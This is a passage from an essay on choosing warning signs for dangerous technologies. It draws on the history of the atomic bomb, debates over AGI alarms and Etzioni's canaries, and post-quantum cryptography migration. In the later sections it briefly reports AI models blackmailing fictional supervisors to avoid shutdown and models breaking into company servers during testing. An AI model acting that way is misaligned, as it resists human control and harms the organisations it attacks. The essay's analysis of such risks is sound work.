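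Even then, most of those involved thought a bomb was remote. Bohr had realised that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, an isotope (a form of an element with a particular mass) that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April he argued that nobody could separate enough of it, because making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was roughly right about the effort, since the American project eventually cost $2 billion, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make that effort.

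The US government put little money into uranium research in 1939. The Navy offered the Carnegie Institution in Washington $1,500 for research, and the institution declined the money but agreed to do the work. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a single uranium bomb carried by boat might destroy a port. The letter reached Roosevelt in October, and he appointed a committee. At its first meeting the Army's representative argued that troops' morale wins wars, not weapons. The physicist Eugene Wigner asked whether the Army then needed such a large budget, and the officer agreed to provide the money. The $6,000 the committee had promised arrived the following spring. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did a single experiment towards a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

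When war broke out in September 1939, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to fission, according to Badash and colleagues. An observer who took that office as a sign of seriousness would have picked the wrong country, because the Germans never built a working reactor, let alone a bomb.

### What Fermi said

The most repeated story about expert doubt comes from these first weeks. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the work should be secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. In Szilard's version, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

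Later accounts make Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, his essay on why nobody will get a clear warning of advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2017) writes that Fermi voiced "90% confidence that it was impossible" to sustain a chain reaction with uranium. Fermi had said 10% when a colleague asked him for a number, which is arithmetically the same, but he was not declaring that it couldn't be done. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, moves straight from the street crossing in 1933 to the conversation with Fermi, leaving out the discovery of fission. This makes it seem that Fermi was rejecting the whole idea of a chain reaction, when his doubt was about a quantity that nobody had yet measured.

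The 10% figure appears to rest on Szilard's memory alone. He told the story in taped interviews about two decades later, and in it he turns out to be right. The story may still be true, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

Evidence from 1939 shows that Fermi doubted the bomb but did not dismiss it. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, mentions an account in which Fermi estimated how big a hole a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan, before he decided that fission probably released too few neutrons. He had raised the possibility of a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington before Szilard could reach him. In late February a news agency quoted him as saying that the possibility was certainly there. He briefed the Navy in March, and throughout this period he was trying to measure how many neutrons fission released.

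If Fermi did say 10%, it was a reasonable guess on the evidence he had. He thought the cautious response was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. By the break-even test for expected value, Szilard was right about any precaution no more burdensome than delaying a few papers, provided that it would have worked.

### 1940 to 1942: an estimate, the funds and a reactor

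Early estimates of the critical mass ran to tons, because they were for natural uranium. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated how much nearly pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their memorandum for the British government put it at a few kilograms at most, and suggested how to bring the pieces together fast enough to stop the bomb going off too early. The figure was much too low; the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. But an aircraft could carry either amount, so a bomb was still practical.

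The public heard something very different. *Don't Worry*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg, describes a magazine article from about two years before the Manhattan Project began. According to the article, neutrons had died away in a French experiment with uranium under water, and most scientists thought this was very likely true in general.

The memorandum led Britain to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable and might be ready by the end of 1943. In the United States, an advisory group had been discussing sums of about half a million dollars when the government dissolved it in June 1940, because Fermi and Szilard weren't citizens and Wigner had become one only recently. That stopped work for about six months. Columbia then received a $40,000 contract, but the chemist Harold Urey was under orders not to discuss uranium-235 separation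 with Fermi or Szilard. Szilard thought this was why no American physicist could tell the government that a bomb was feasible until the British pointed it out.

In June 1942 Roosevelt approved building plants that officials expected to cost about $80 million. On 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium that sustained a chain reaction.

### Choosing among the markers

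The table counts the time from each event to the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

| Marker | Event | Date | Time left | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Szilard's chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 11 months | No, though he told a few physicists |
| Demonstrated key effect | Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 8 months | Yes, within weeks |
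| Demonstrated key effect | Neutrons from fission | March 1939 | 6 years 5 months | Yes |
| Credible design estimate | Frisch and Peierls memorandum | March 1940 | 5 years 5 months | No |
| Credible design estimate | MAUD report | July 1941 | 4 years 1 month | No |
| Large funding | Roosevelt approves the plants | June 1942 | 3 years 2 months | No |
| Working prototype | First reactor | December 1942 | 2 years 8 months | No |

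More than nine years separate the first date from the last, and each marker is debatable. For example, a reactor is not a bomb, so someone who insisted on a working prototype of the weapon would have waited until the first test on 16 July 1945, which left three weeks to prepare before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The earliest marker gives the most warning, but it would also have produced the most false alarms, because people propose mechanisms constantly and most come to nothing. Szilard's 1934 mechanism used the wrong element, and his colleagues were right that it wouldn't work. The later markers are more reliable because by the time they appear, somebody has done most of the work.

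Secrecy makes the choice even harder. Everything in the table after March 1939 was secret, so an outsider who missed the meaning of fission, or who sensibly waited for better evidence, would have seen no further marker until the bomb fell. At best, they could have noticed that physicists had stopped publishing on fission, as Flyorov did.

Work on a fission bomb probably first met the definition of a serious attempt sometime between the Frisch and Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report. Before that, people were making deliberate efforts with a little money, but few who understood the subject thought that their route led to a usable bomb. This is much easier to see now than it was in 1940, when a physicist could reasonably have read the memorandum as one more optimistic calculation. The warning times are also a poor guide to how long other technologies will take after similar events, because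 a government would probably not have spent $2 billion so quickly in peacetime.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard was already asking for secrecy in 1935, when there was not yet much to hide. He proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late". According to Weart, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

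In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to withhold results on neutrons from fission, and said he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. His letter made clear that Columbia was working on fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March the team published the discovery that fission releases neutrons.

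Szilard and Teller had meanwhile persuaded Fermi to hold back Columbia's results. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's view. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He and his friends now tried to get everyone to agree to hold back results. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain, and so did the Carnegie group in Washington. The editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, cooperated, and Bohr went along with the plan though he doubted it would work.

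Joliot refused. He believed in openness among scientists, and he feared that others would publish first and that his team would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He also doubted that anybody could keep papers circulating in four countries from reaching Germany. An American news agency's mistaken report that the Carnegie group had already made the same discovery as the French also contributed to the refusal. The proposal seemed to come from a couple of refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department, and Weart thinks that Joliot's team might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

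One refusal ended the scheme. The Columbia group published its results, and on 22 April Joliot's team published a paper estimating that each fission released more than three neutrons. Within days, physicists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments, and a conference in Berlin had decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Soviet scientists may also have reacted to the paper.

The second attempt worked better because the war had changed people's minds. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he gave way after the head of his department asked as well. Louis Turner of Princeton then held back a paper predicting that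 a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which was used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. By the summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was checking American papers on fission before journals printed them, without any government involvement.

The figure for carbon's neutron absorption was probably the most valuable secret. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. With the correct figure, they might have avoided this mistake. But secrecy also misled Britain. French physicists who had escaped there regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and the British adopted their view.

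In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), his secrecy probably slowed the German project, but this may not have made much difference because that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

### Whether early concern reduced the danger

Szilard's patent achieved little because, although it stayed secret until 1949, other physicists thought of the chain reaction themselves after the discovery of fission. The letter to Roosevelt is more controversial. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, while MIRI reports that the committee it produced does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The idle months of 1939 and 1940 and the effect of the British findings support MIRI's view. Badash and colleagues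 also think other events would probably have led to a bomb project without the letter.

Besides writing letters, Szilard worked out with Fermi how to arrange uranium in graphite, and the Nuclear Museum credits him with helping to find and remove the boron contaminating the graphite. The first reactor needed both advances, and later reactors produced the plutonium for one of the two bombs. His early concern therefore probably made the weapon available somewhat sooner, though nobody can say by how many months.

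He did this because he thought that only an American bomb could deter a German one. If Germany had been close to building one, his work might have prevented a catastrophe. It wasn't, and by the spring of 1945 he was asking what the American bomb was now for. He warned that using it could start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he organised a petition against dropping it on Japanese cities. Fear that somebody else will build a weapon first is a strong reason both to take its possibility seriously and to build it.

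Szilard's failure to raise £2,000 may have mattered more than anything he achieved. A systematic search for elements that release extra neutrons would have reached uranium, possibly by 1935. Success wasn't certain, since Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 without realising that it had split. But Szilard would have been looking for the right effect, and if he had found it, Germany could have had several more years to work on a bomb before the war. According to Physics World, he was later glad that he had not started the search in Britain. The study would have been very cheap for preparatory work, but its main effect might have been to show everyone how to start work on a bomb.

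## Setting warning signs in advance: the case of artificial general intelligence

The events that mattered in the story of fission are easy to pick out in hindsight, but people who want to put off concern about artificial general intelligence have to choose their warning signs in advance. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, did so in the same 2020 article in which he dismissed planning for unlikely disasters.

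Etzioni called his signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his article, which argues that once a canary collapses, people will have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide which lines AI should never cross. Choosing canaries in advance improves on the plain deferral criterion because it specifies what would end the wait. But it works only if the sign comes early enough, people recognise it, and they then act as they said they would.

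### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for a sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued three years earlier, in the essay that overstated Fermi's doubts, that people would not recognise any such sign. His argument starts from the fact that fire alarms are poor evidence of fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke from under a door is much better evidence, yet people often hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when they hear an alarm.

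His explanation is that an alarm creates *common knowledge*. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but never an alarm, because after each advance somebody could reasonably say that it meant little.

Yudkowsky also thought that experts would be unable to see the technology coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. But he argues that they usually mean "I don't see how to do it", and an engineer can feel that way whether a breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

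A forecast can correctly stay at "20 years away" for decades. Suppose a project has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding each year, however long people have been working on it. The expected wait is 20 years at the start and still 20 years just before the project succeeds, so an honest forecaster would give no warning. A warning sign helps only if it shows that the yearly chance of success has changed.

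Even when the odds do change, most people in the field may not know. A technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, but everyone else judges how far off it is from what they know themselves. Researchers also tend to judge the distance by how hard their work is with this year's tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years old the field's abilities with neural networks would have to be before a computer science graduate with current tools could match any of them in a week. The most common answer was five years. If that is right, the difficulty of today's work is a poor guide to what will be difficult in five years.

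His best evidence is a question he put to a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large". At the time, programs scored 50% to 60%.

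The second forecast seems to have come true, since the best programs were still at about 70% early in 2019. By the end of that year, one had reached 90%. The panellist's forecast was right for two years, but it would have done very little to prepare anyone for the improvement in the third.

Yudkowsky chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, as Sandberg did with his successful inventions, so they don't show how often experts are surprised. At most, they show that nobody should count on an alarm, which is a weaker claim than his flat statement that there will never be one.

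### The room full of smoke

For the claim about embarrassment, Yudkowsky relies on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke came through a vent while students were filling in a questionnaire (*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three real students sat together, somebody reported it in three of the eight groups.

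Yudkowsky gives these figures correctly. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would do so 98% of the time, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups.

His explanation for them is less secure. He says the students were afraid of looking panicky, but those who stayed in the room told the researchers they had decided it wasn't a fire. They thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas. They may have been fooling themselves, but Latané and Darley also leaned towards thinking that calm companions change what people believe about the danger. If so, giving people in a group permission to leave won't be enough, because they need to be convinced that the danger is real.

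A later paper, *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, reports that people in violent or dangerous emergencies are no less likely to help when others are present, and may be more likely to. In CCTV footage from three countries, at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten incidents of public aggression. Another paper, *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, says only that the presence of others discourages people less from helping when they think a situation is dangerous. On either account, the smoke experiment is a poor guide to how people act in obvious emergencies. It may still be a good guide to how they respond to AI, because they have to judge whether a new AI system is dangerous, whereas they can easily recognize a fight.

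### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who works on the AI Impacts surveys, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but her reply disputes his account of fire alarms and the idea that people need one (Grace, 2021).

Grace points out that real alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure that social awkwardness killed them, since the alarm may have come too late.

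She thinks that when alarms work, they help in several ways. They wake people who are asleep and make a noise that nobody wants to sit through. In schools and dormitories, staying inside will anger someone in authority. An alarm also gives cautious people something to point to other than their own nerves, and evidence about AI can do the same. "Have you seen what this program can do?" is easier to say than "AI seems scary to me". Evidence can help in this way to a greater or lesser degree, so there doesn't need to be a single moment when everyone agrees.

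Grace thinks that groups normally respond to danger by escalating gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs the air and frowns, and a third gets up to look. The first person to leave risks their reputation and makes it easier for the second to follow. She thinks people came to worry about climate change, the ozone layer and genetic engineering in roughly this way. A few scientists were already concerned about ozone when the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence was strong, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. She also asks whether the groups in the smoke experiment were wrong, since there was no fire.

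She therefore advises that someone whose best guess is that AI needs no action yet shouldn't change their mind merely because no alarm will ever ring. They should keep watching the evidence, and correct for the likelihood that they and everyone around them are trying to look calm. To make this easier for others, she suggests that people discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in front of a hundred colleagues, that researchers publish surveys a worried person can cite, and that companies appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to stop a project. She adds that because people build fire alarms, those who want one for AI could build it by choosing measurable benchmarks and getting agreement on the precautions beforehand.

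Grace is more convincing than Yudkowsky about how people come to act on a danger. But her examples mostly concern harms that build up slowly, which leaves time for concern to grow. She concedes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than average and suspects that coordinated action on it will come too late. Even if societies normally respond to danger through gradual escalation, that may be too slow for AI.

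### What happened to Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni named four warning signs. The least familiar is the automatic formulation of learning problems. A teenager who wants independence sets herself such problems when she decides to take driving lessons, then notices that her parking is bad and practises it. Etzioni said that no machine could do this, even if it could solve the problems that people set for it.

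| Sign | Has it happened? | Evidence | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly | In 2025 the company Sakana AI said its system had proposed a machine-learning question, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop | People set the topic and chose which papers to submit |
| Cars drive themselves at a human level | Mostly | Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and its own figures show fewer injury crashes than human drivers have | The cars keep to mapped areas, and staff advise them remotely when they get stuck |
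| AI doctors | Partly | In 2025 Google researchers reported that their system did better than family doctors on most measures in typed consultations with actors | It could not examine anybody, and a clinic is harder than a simulation |
| An assistant holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes | Anyone could have one with ChatGPT from November 2022 | Whether the program understands what it produces |

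Machines had already made progress toward the fourth canary when Etzioni published his list. As an example of what they couldn't do, he had asked Amazon's Alexa a version of the question about the trophy. But the program that reached 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019 came from researchers at his own institute. They suspected that programs were exploiting flaws in the old questions, so they had written a larger and harder set. Even the head of a leading laboratory had used a consumer speaker as a guide to the state of the art, and it was a poor one.

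Some people did change course after chatbots became good. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up an institute to test the most advanced models. There is little sign that Etzioni's list prompted these changes. It had no official standing and assigned no tasks.

His promise of ample time has not held up well. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, robust off-switches are still a research problem. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions controlled simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. But *new article from oren etzioni* makes a fair point in his favour, which is that nobody could put driverless cars or AI doctors into ordinary use without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. Waymo's engineers have done much of that work for cars. The post acknowledges that whether this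 work helps with a system that can do almost anything is a separate question.

### Go, and a set of puzzles

An earlier candidate for a warning sign was a program beating the best players at the board game Go, which some people had expected to happen shortly before general AI. Many specialists thought this was still about ten years away. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

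Yudkowsky took AlphaGo seriously because its methods looked more general than those of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. From Deep Blue's win, he says, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess with methods that were useless for anything else. Etzioni saw AlphaGo's success as a victory for the human engineers who had framed the problem. He noted that AlphaZero, a successor that learned world-class Go in a few hours, had hardly broadened its scope since 2017.

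The largest reaction may have come from China, whose government published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". If he was right, the sign did change what people did, by prompting them to build faster.

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published another test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles use coloured grids, and the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. People find most of them easy, but language models did very badly for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the organisers' spending limit and 88% with much more computing power.

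Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He also said that o3 was not a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks, and his organisation released a harder version of the test three months later. He had been saying all year that passing the test would not prove that general AI had arrived, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing the rules. But people who had treated ARC as a warning sign now had to decide what passing it indicated. The organisers had arranged one response in advance, a $600,000 prize, but o3 wasn't eligible for it.

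### Why signs stay arguable

Much of the trouble is vague wording. "Substantive dialogue on a rich topic" doesn't specify how long the conversation should last or who judges it. The same is true of the full Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Etzioni said that passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Few people concluded that human-level AI had arrived. They could object that five minutes was too short, because Etzioni hadn't said how long would be enough.

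There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky describes. Suppose experts list twenty tasks they believe require general intelligence, and they are wrong about three. Programs will probably master those three first, because they have shortcuts. When the experts then say a task was easier than they had thought, they may be telling the truth. But they would say the same thing if they were making excuses, and an outsider can't easily tell the difference.

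One way around this is to look for several very different abilities in a single system that nobody has specially prepared for any of them, because a shortcut that works for chess won't help with parking a car. Neither Go nor ARC met this condition. Etzioni's canaries would come closer if one program had to pass them all.

Even a dramatic event can remain disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, according to Boston 25 News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations. Observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in these cases.

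Two well-informed people drew opposite conclusions from the Hugging Face break-in. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like general AI may already exist. Yet in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he rates extinction by AI as about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the break-in as following almost the same course as an attempt by AI to take over. In Christiano's view, the main things missing were treating humans as obstacles and aiming for a complete takeover. He thinks developers should probably slow down now.

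If Kaplan is right that general AI may have arrived, waiting for it to arrive could not have settled the argument about its dangers, because people can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Each sign of capability should therefore be paired with a sign of danger, such as a system breaking out of a test that its developers believed was secure.

### The cost of false alarms

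Yudkowsky's essay tempts people to sound the alarm themselves. In April 2022, a member of an online forum did so after a week of impressive AI papers. The writer estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. The writer urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning, to switch to mass advocacy among AI experts. The writer said that raising a false alarm was not a worry because the systems would clearly matter even if the worst didn't happen.

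By 10 April the writer had withdrawn the call as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised. Readers had objected that it contained no plan. One feared that the movement would lose its credibility for nothing. Another thought that a successful alarm would make governments rush out badly aimed bans to show that they were doing something.

The writer didn't withdraw the forecast. Three to seven years from April 2022 runs from 2025 to 2029, so nobody can yet say that the timing was wrong. But the alarm failed. The writer told people to be alarmed without telling them what to do.

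Repeated false alarms also lead people to stop listening. If each false alarm persuades a tenth of the remaining listeners to ignore the next, only 53% are still listening after six. After the 2023 statement on extinction, some people who shared its concern worried that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, politicians who had spoken up might look silly just as the danger was becoming real.

Many warnings are hard to check even afterwards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If no takeover happens, he can say that the safeguards worked, and he may be right. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which no event in the following year could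 disprove.

How many false alarms to tolerate depends on what the response costs. If a correct early warning saves $10 million, a sign that triggers a $100,000 review breaks even when it is right one time in a hundred. People should therefore respond cheaply to early, doubtful signs and keep expensive responses for signs that are hard to explain away.

### Writing the plan down first

Yudkowsky says that anyone who proposes to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when, as they would if aliens were due to land in thirty years, an example from Stuart Russell. He suspects that people without a schedule are just putting off the work. A schedule takes an afternoon to write and is a fair test of whether the proposal is serious.

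A warning sign needs a measurement, a threshold and a date for checking it, because without a date nobody will check. Someone has to decide the response while the sign still seems remote, when, as Grace observes, a cautious rule embarrasses nobody. One named person has to be responsible for declaring that the sign has appeared. The table shows Etzioni's sign about cars rewritten in this way, with invented details.

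| | As Etzioni wrote it | As a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Human-level driving | Over 100 million miles in at least ten cities, cars with nobody at the wheel have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads |
| Date | None | An outside statistician checks every January |
| Response | Design off-switches and agree on red lines | Within 90 days, the government pays for a $20 million programme of research on off-switches |
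| Person responsible | Nobody | The head of the national AI testing institute |

The plan should also specify what happens if the measurement is unclear. A sensible rule is to begin the responses that take little effort whenever there is doubt, since requiring certainty gives everyone a reason to keep arguing.

None of this shows that the sign is a good one. Driving could turn out to have a shortcut, as chess did. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose choosing signs by asking a range of experts to draw a shared map of which advances would lead to which others. An ability that many others depend on makes a better warning sign than one that is merely impressive. The map can still be wrong, but other people can see the reasoning and correct it.

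AI companies have tried something close to this. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic promised to tighten security against theft of the model and strengthen barriers to dangerous requests. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it applied these protections, saying that it hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

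The response did follow, and doubt was enough to trigger it, as it should be. But about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by certain employees who already had access to the systems that handled the model. There may have been good practical reasons for this, since insiders are very hard to guard against, but the company still changed its promise just before it had to keep it. The protections were also a fairly small burden, because they didn't stop the release, so we can learn little from the episode about whether a company would honour a threshold that required it to halt.

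The same company chose the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. An outside body could at least judge the results, and a law could make the company's response compulsory. The United States government has opted for a weaker arrangement. According to TVW, developers let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release under a voluntary partnership, but no industry-wide rule requires this.

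## Comparing the time preparation takes with the time available

Even a carefully written plan fails if the response takes longer than the time left after the sign appears.

### Russell's aliens

In a story from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, retold in Time's article *Stuart Russell*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The aliens get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

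The reply that the aliens are decades away leaves out how long preparation would take. It might be harmless if humanity needed only five years to get ready, and Yudkowsky's demand for a schedule is a way to find out how many years it needs. Suppose planners think they would need four years to agree who is in charge, eight to design defences and fifteen to build them, and that these stages cannot overlap. The total is 27 years, so to be ready for an arrival in 30 they have to begin within three. If the whole job took ten years, they could safely spend the next twenty on something else.

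Nobody knows in advance when most dangerous technologies will arrive, so people who wait for a sign will have only the warning time between that sign and the technology's arrival. The timing rule is therefore to start now if preparation may take longer than the warning time. The possibility is enough because nobody knows either figure exactly, and because starting too late can do far more damage than starting too early.

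In 2023, Omaar's *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* called such preparation as preposterous as preparing for an alien invasion. Russell's story doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that the email has arrived.

### What a quantum computer would break

Encryption is a good test of the rule because people have tried to estimate both the preparation time and the time available. Before two computers that have never been in contact can exchange secrets, they have to agree on a key over a network where anybody may be listening. One common method, RSA, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In RSA-2048, the usual size, the public number has about 617 digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*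 (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best conventional attack would take about 2¹¹² operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than 160 million years.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep only the remainders. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share with 15 its prime factors, 3 and 5 respectively. With a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process an enormous number of powers in combination and make them interfere, so that the length of the pattern shows up in the result.

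Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common way to agree on a key. The ciphers that scramble the message once both sides have the key are much less vulnerable. The best known quantum attack on AES-128, a standard cipher of this kind, would still need about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another.

Encrypted messages are at risk before anyone has built a capable quantum computer. A spy can record an encrypted conversation today, including the exchange that set up its key, and store it until such a computer exists. The spy can then work out the key and read the conversation. A better cipher introduced in the meantime protects only later messages. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency says attackers are already collecting data this way.

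Digital signatures, which show that a message or software update is genuine, by contrast usually only need to be replaced before the machine arrives, because nobody can forge one without the machine. The exception is equipment that leaves the factory with signature-checking code that nobody can change.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time have to change even sooner than others. According to Mosca's inequality, data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to migrate to new ciphers, and *z* is the number of years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break the current ones.

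Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 8, and the machine is 15 years away. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 18 years, three more than the time available. Messages sent in the first five years will no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. Messages sent between year 5 and year 8 will still use the old cipher and still need to be secret in year 15, so three years of messages will be exposed.

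The table keeps the 8 and the 15 and changes how long the data must stay secret.

| What needs protecting | *x* | *x* + *y* | Result when *z* is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on software updates | 0 | 8 | Seven years to spare |
| Business plans | 5 | 13 | Two years to spare |
| Diplomatic cables | 10 | 18 | Three years of messages exposed |
| Medical records | 30 | 38 | Every message before the migration ends, and fifteen years of earlier ones |

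In the last row, *x* is larger than *z*, so even an instant migration would come too late for some of the records. The first row shows the simple form of the timing rule, where *x* is zero and only preparation has to fit into the time left. That form is right for most technologies because, like mirror bacteria, they can't do harm retroactively.

### How long migration takes

Cryptographers began looking for ciphers that could resist quantum attack when quantum computers could do only trivial calculations. In 2001 researchers at IBM used seven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to factor 15. Cryptographers held their first conference on quantum-resistant ciphers in 2006, and one of the candidates they discussed dated from 1978. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its search for standards in 2016 (Smith, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography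 Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*, 2026). Groups from 25 countries proposed 82 algorithms (Infobae, *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica*, 2026). NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

That took eight years, and a standard doesn't protect anyone until products that use it are installed. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's finding that earlier changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. Companies have to build the new method into their products, customers have to buy them, and engineers have to make them work with older equipment. At that pace, the migration that began with the 2016 search would end between 2034 and 2044. If NIST had started in 2026 instead, the migration would end between 2044 and 2054.

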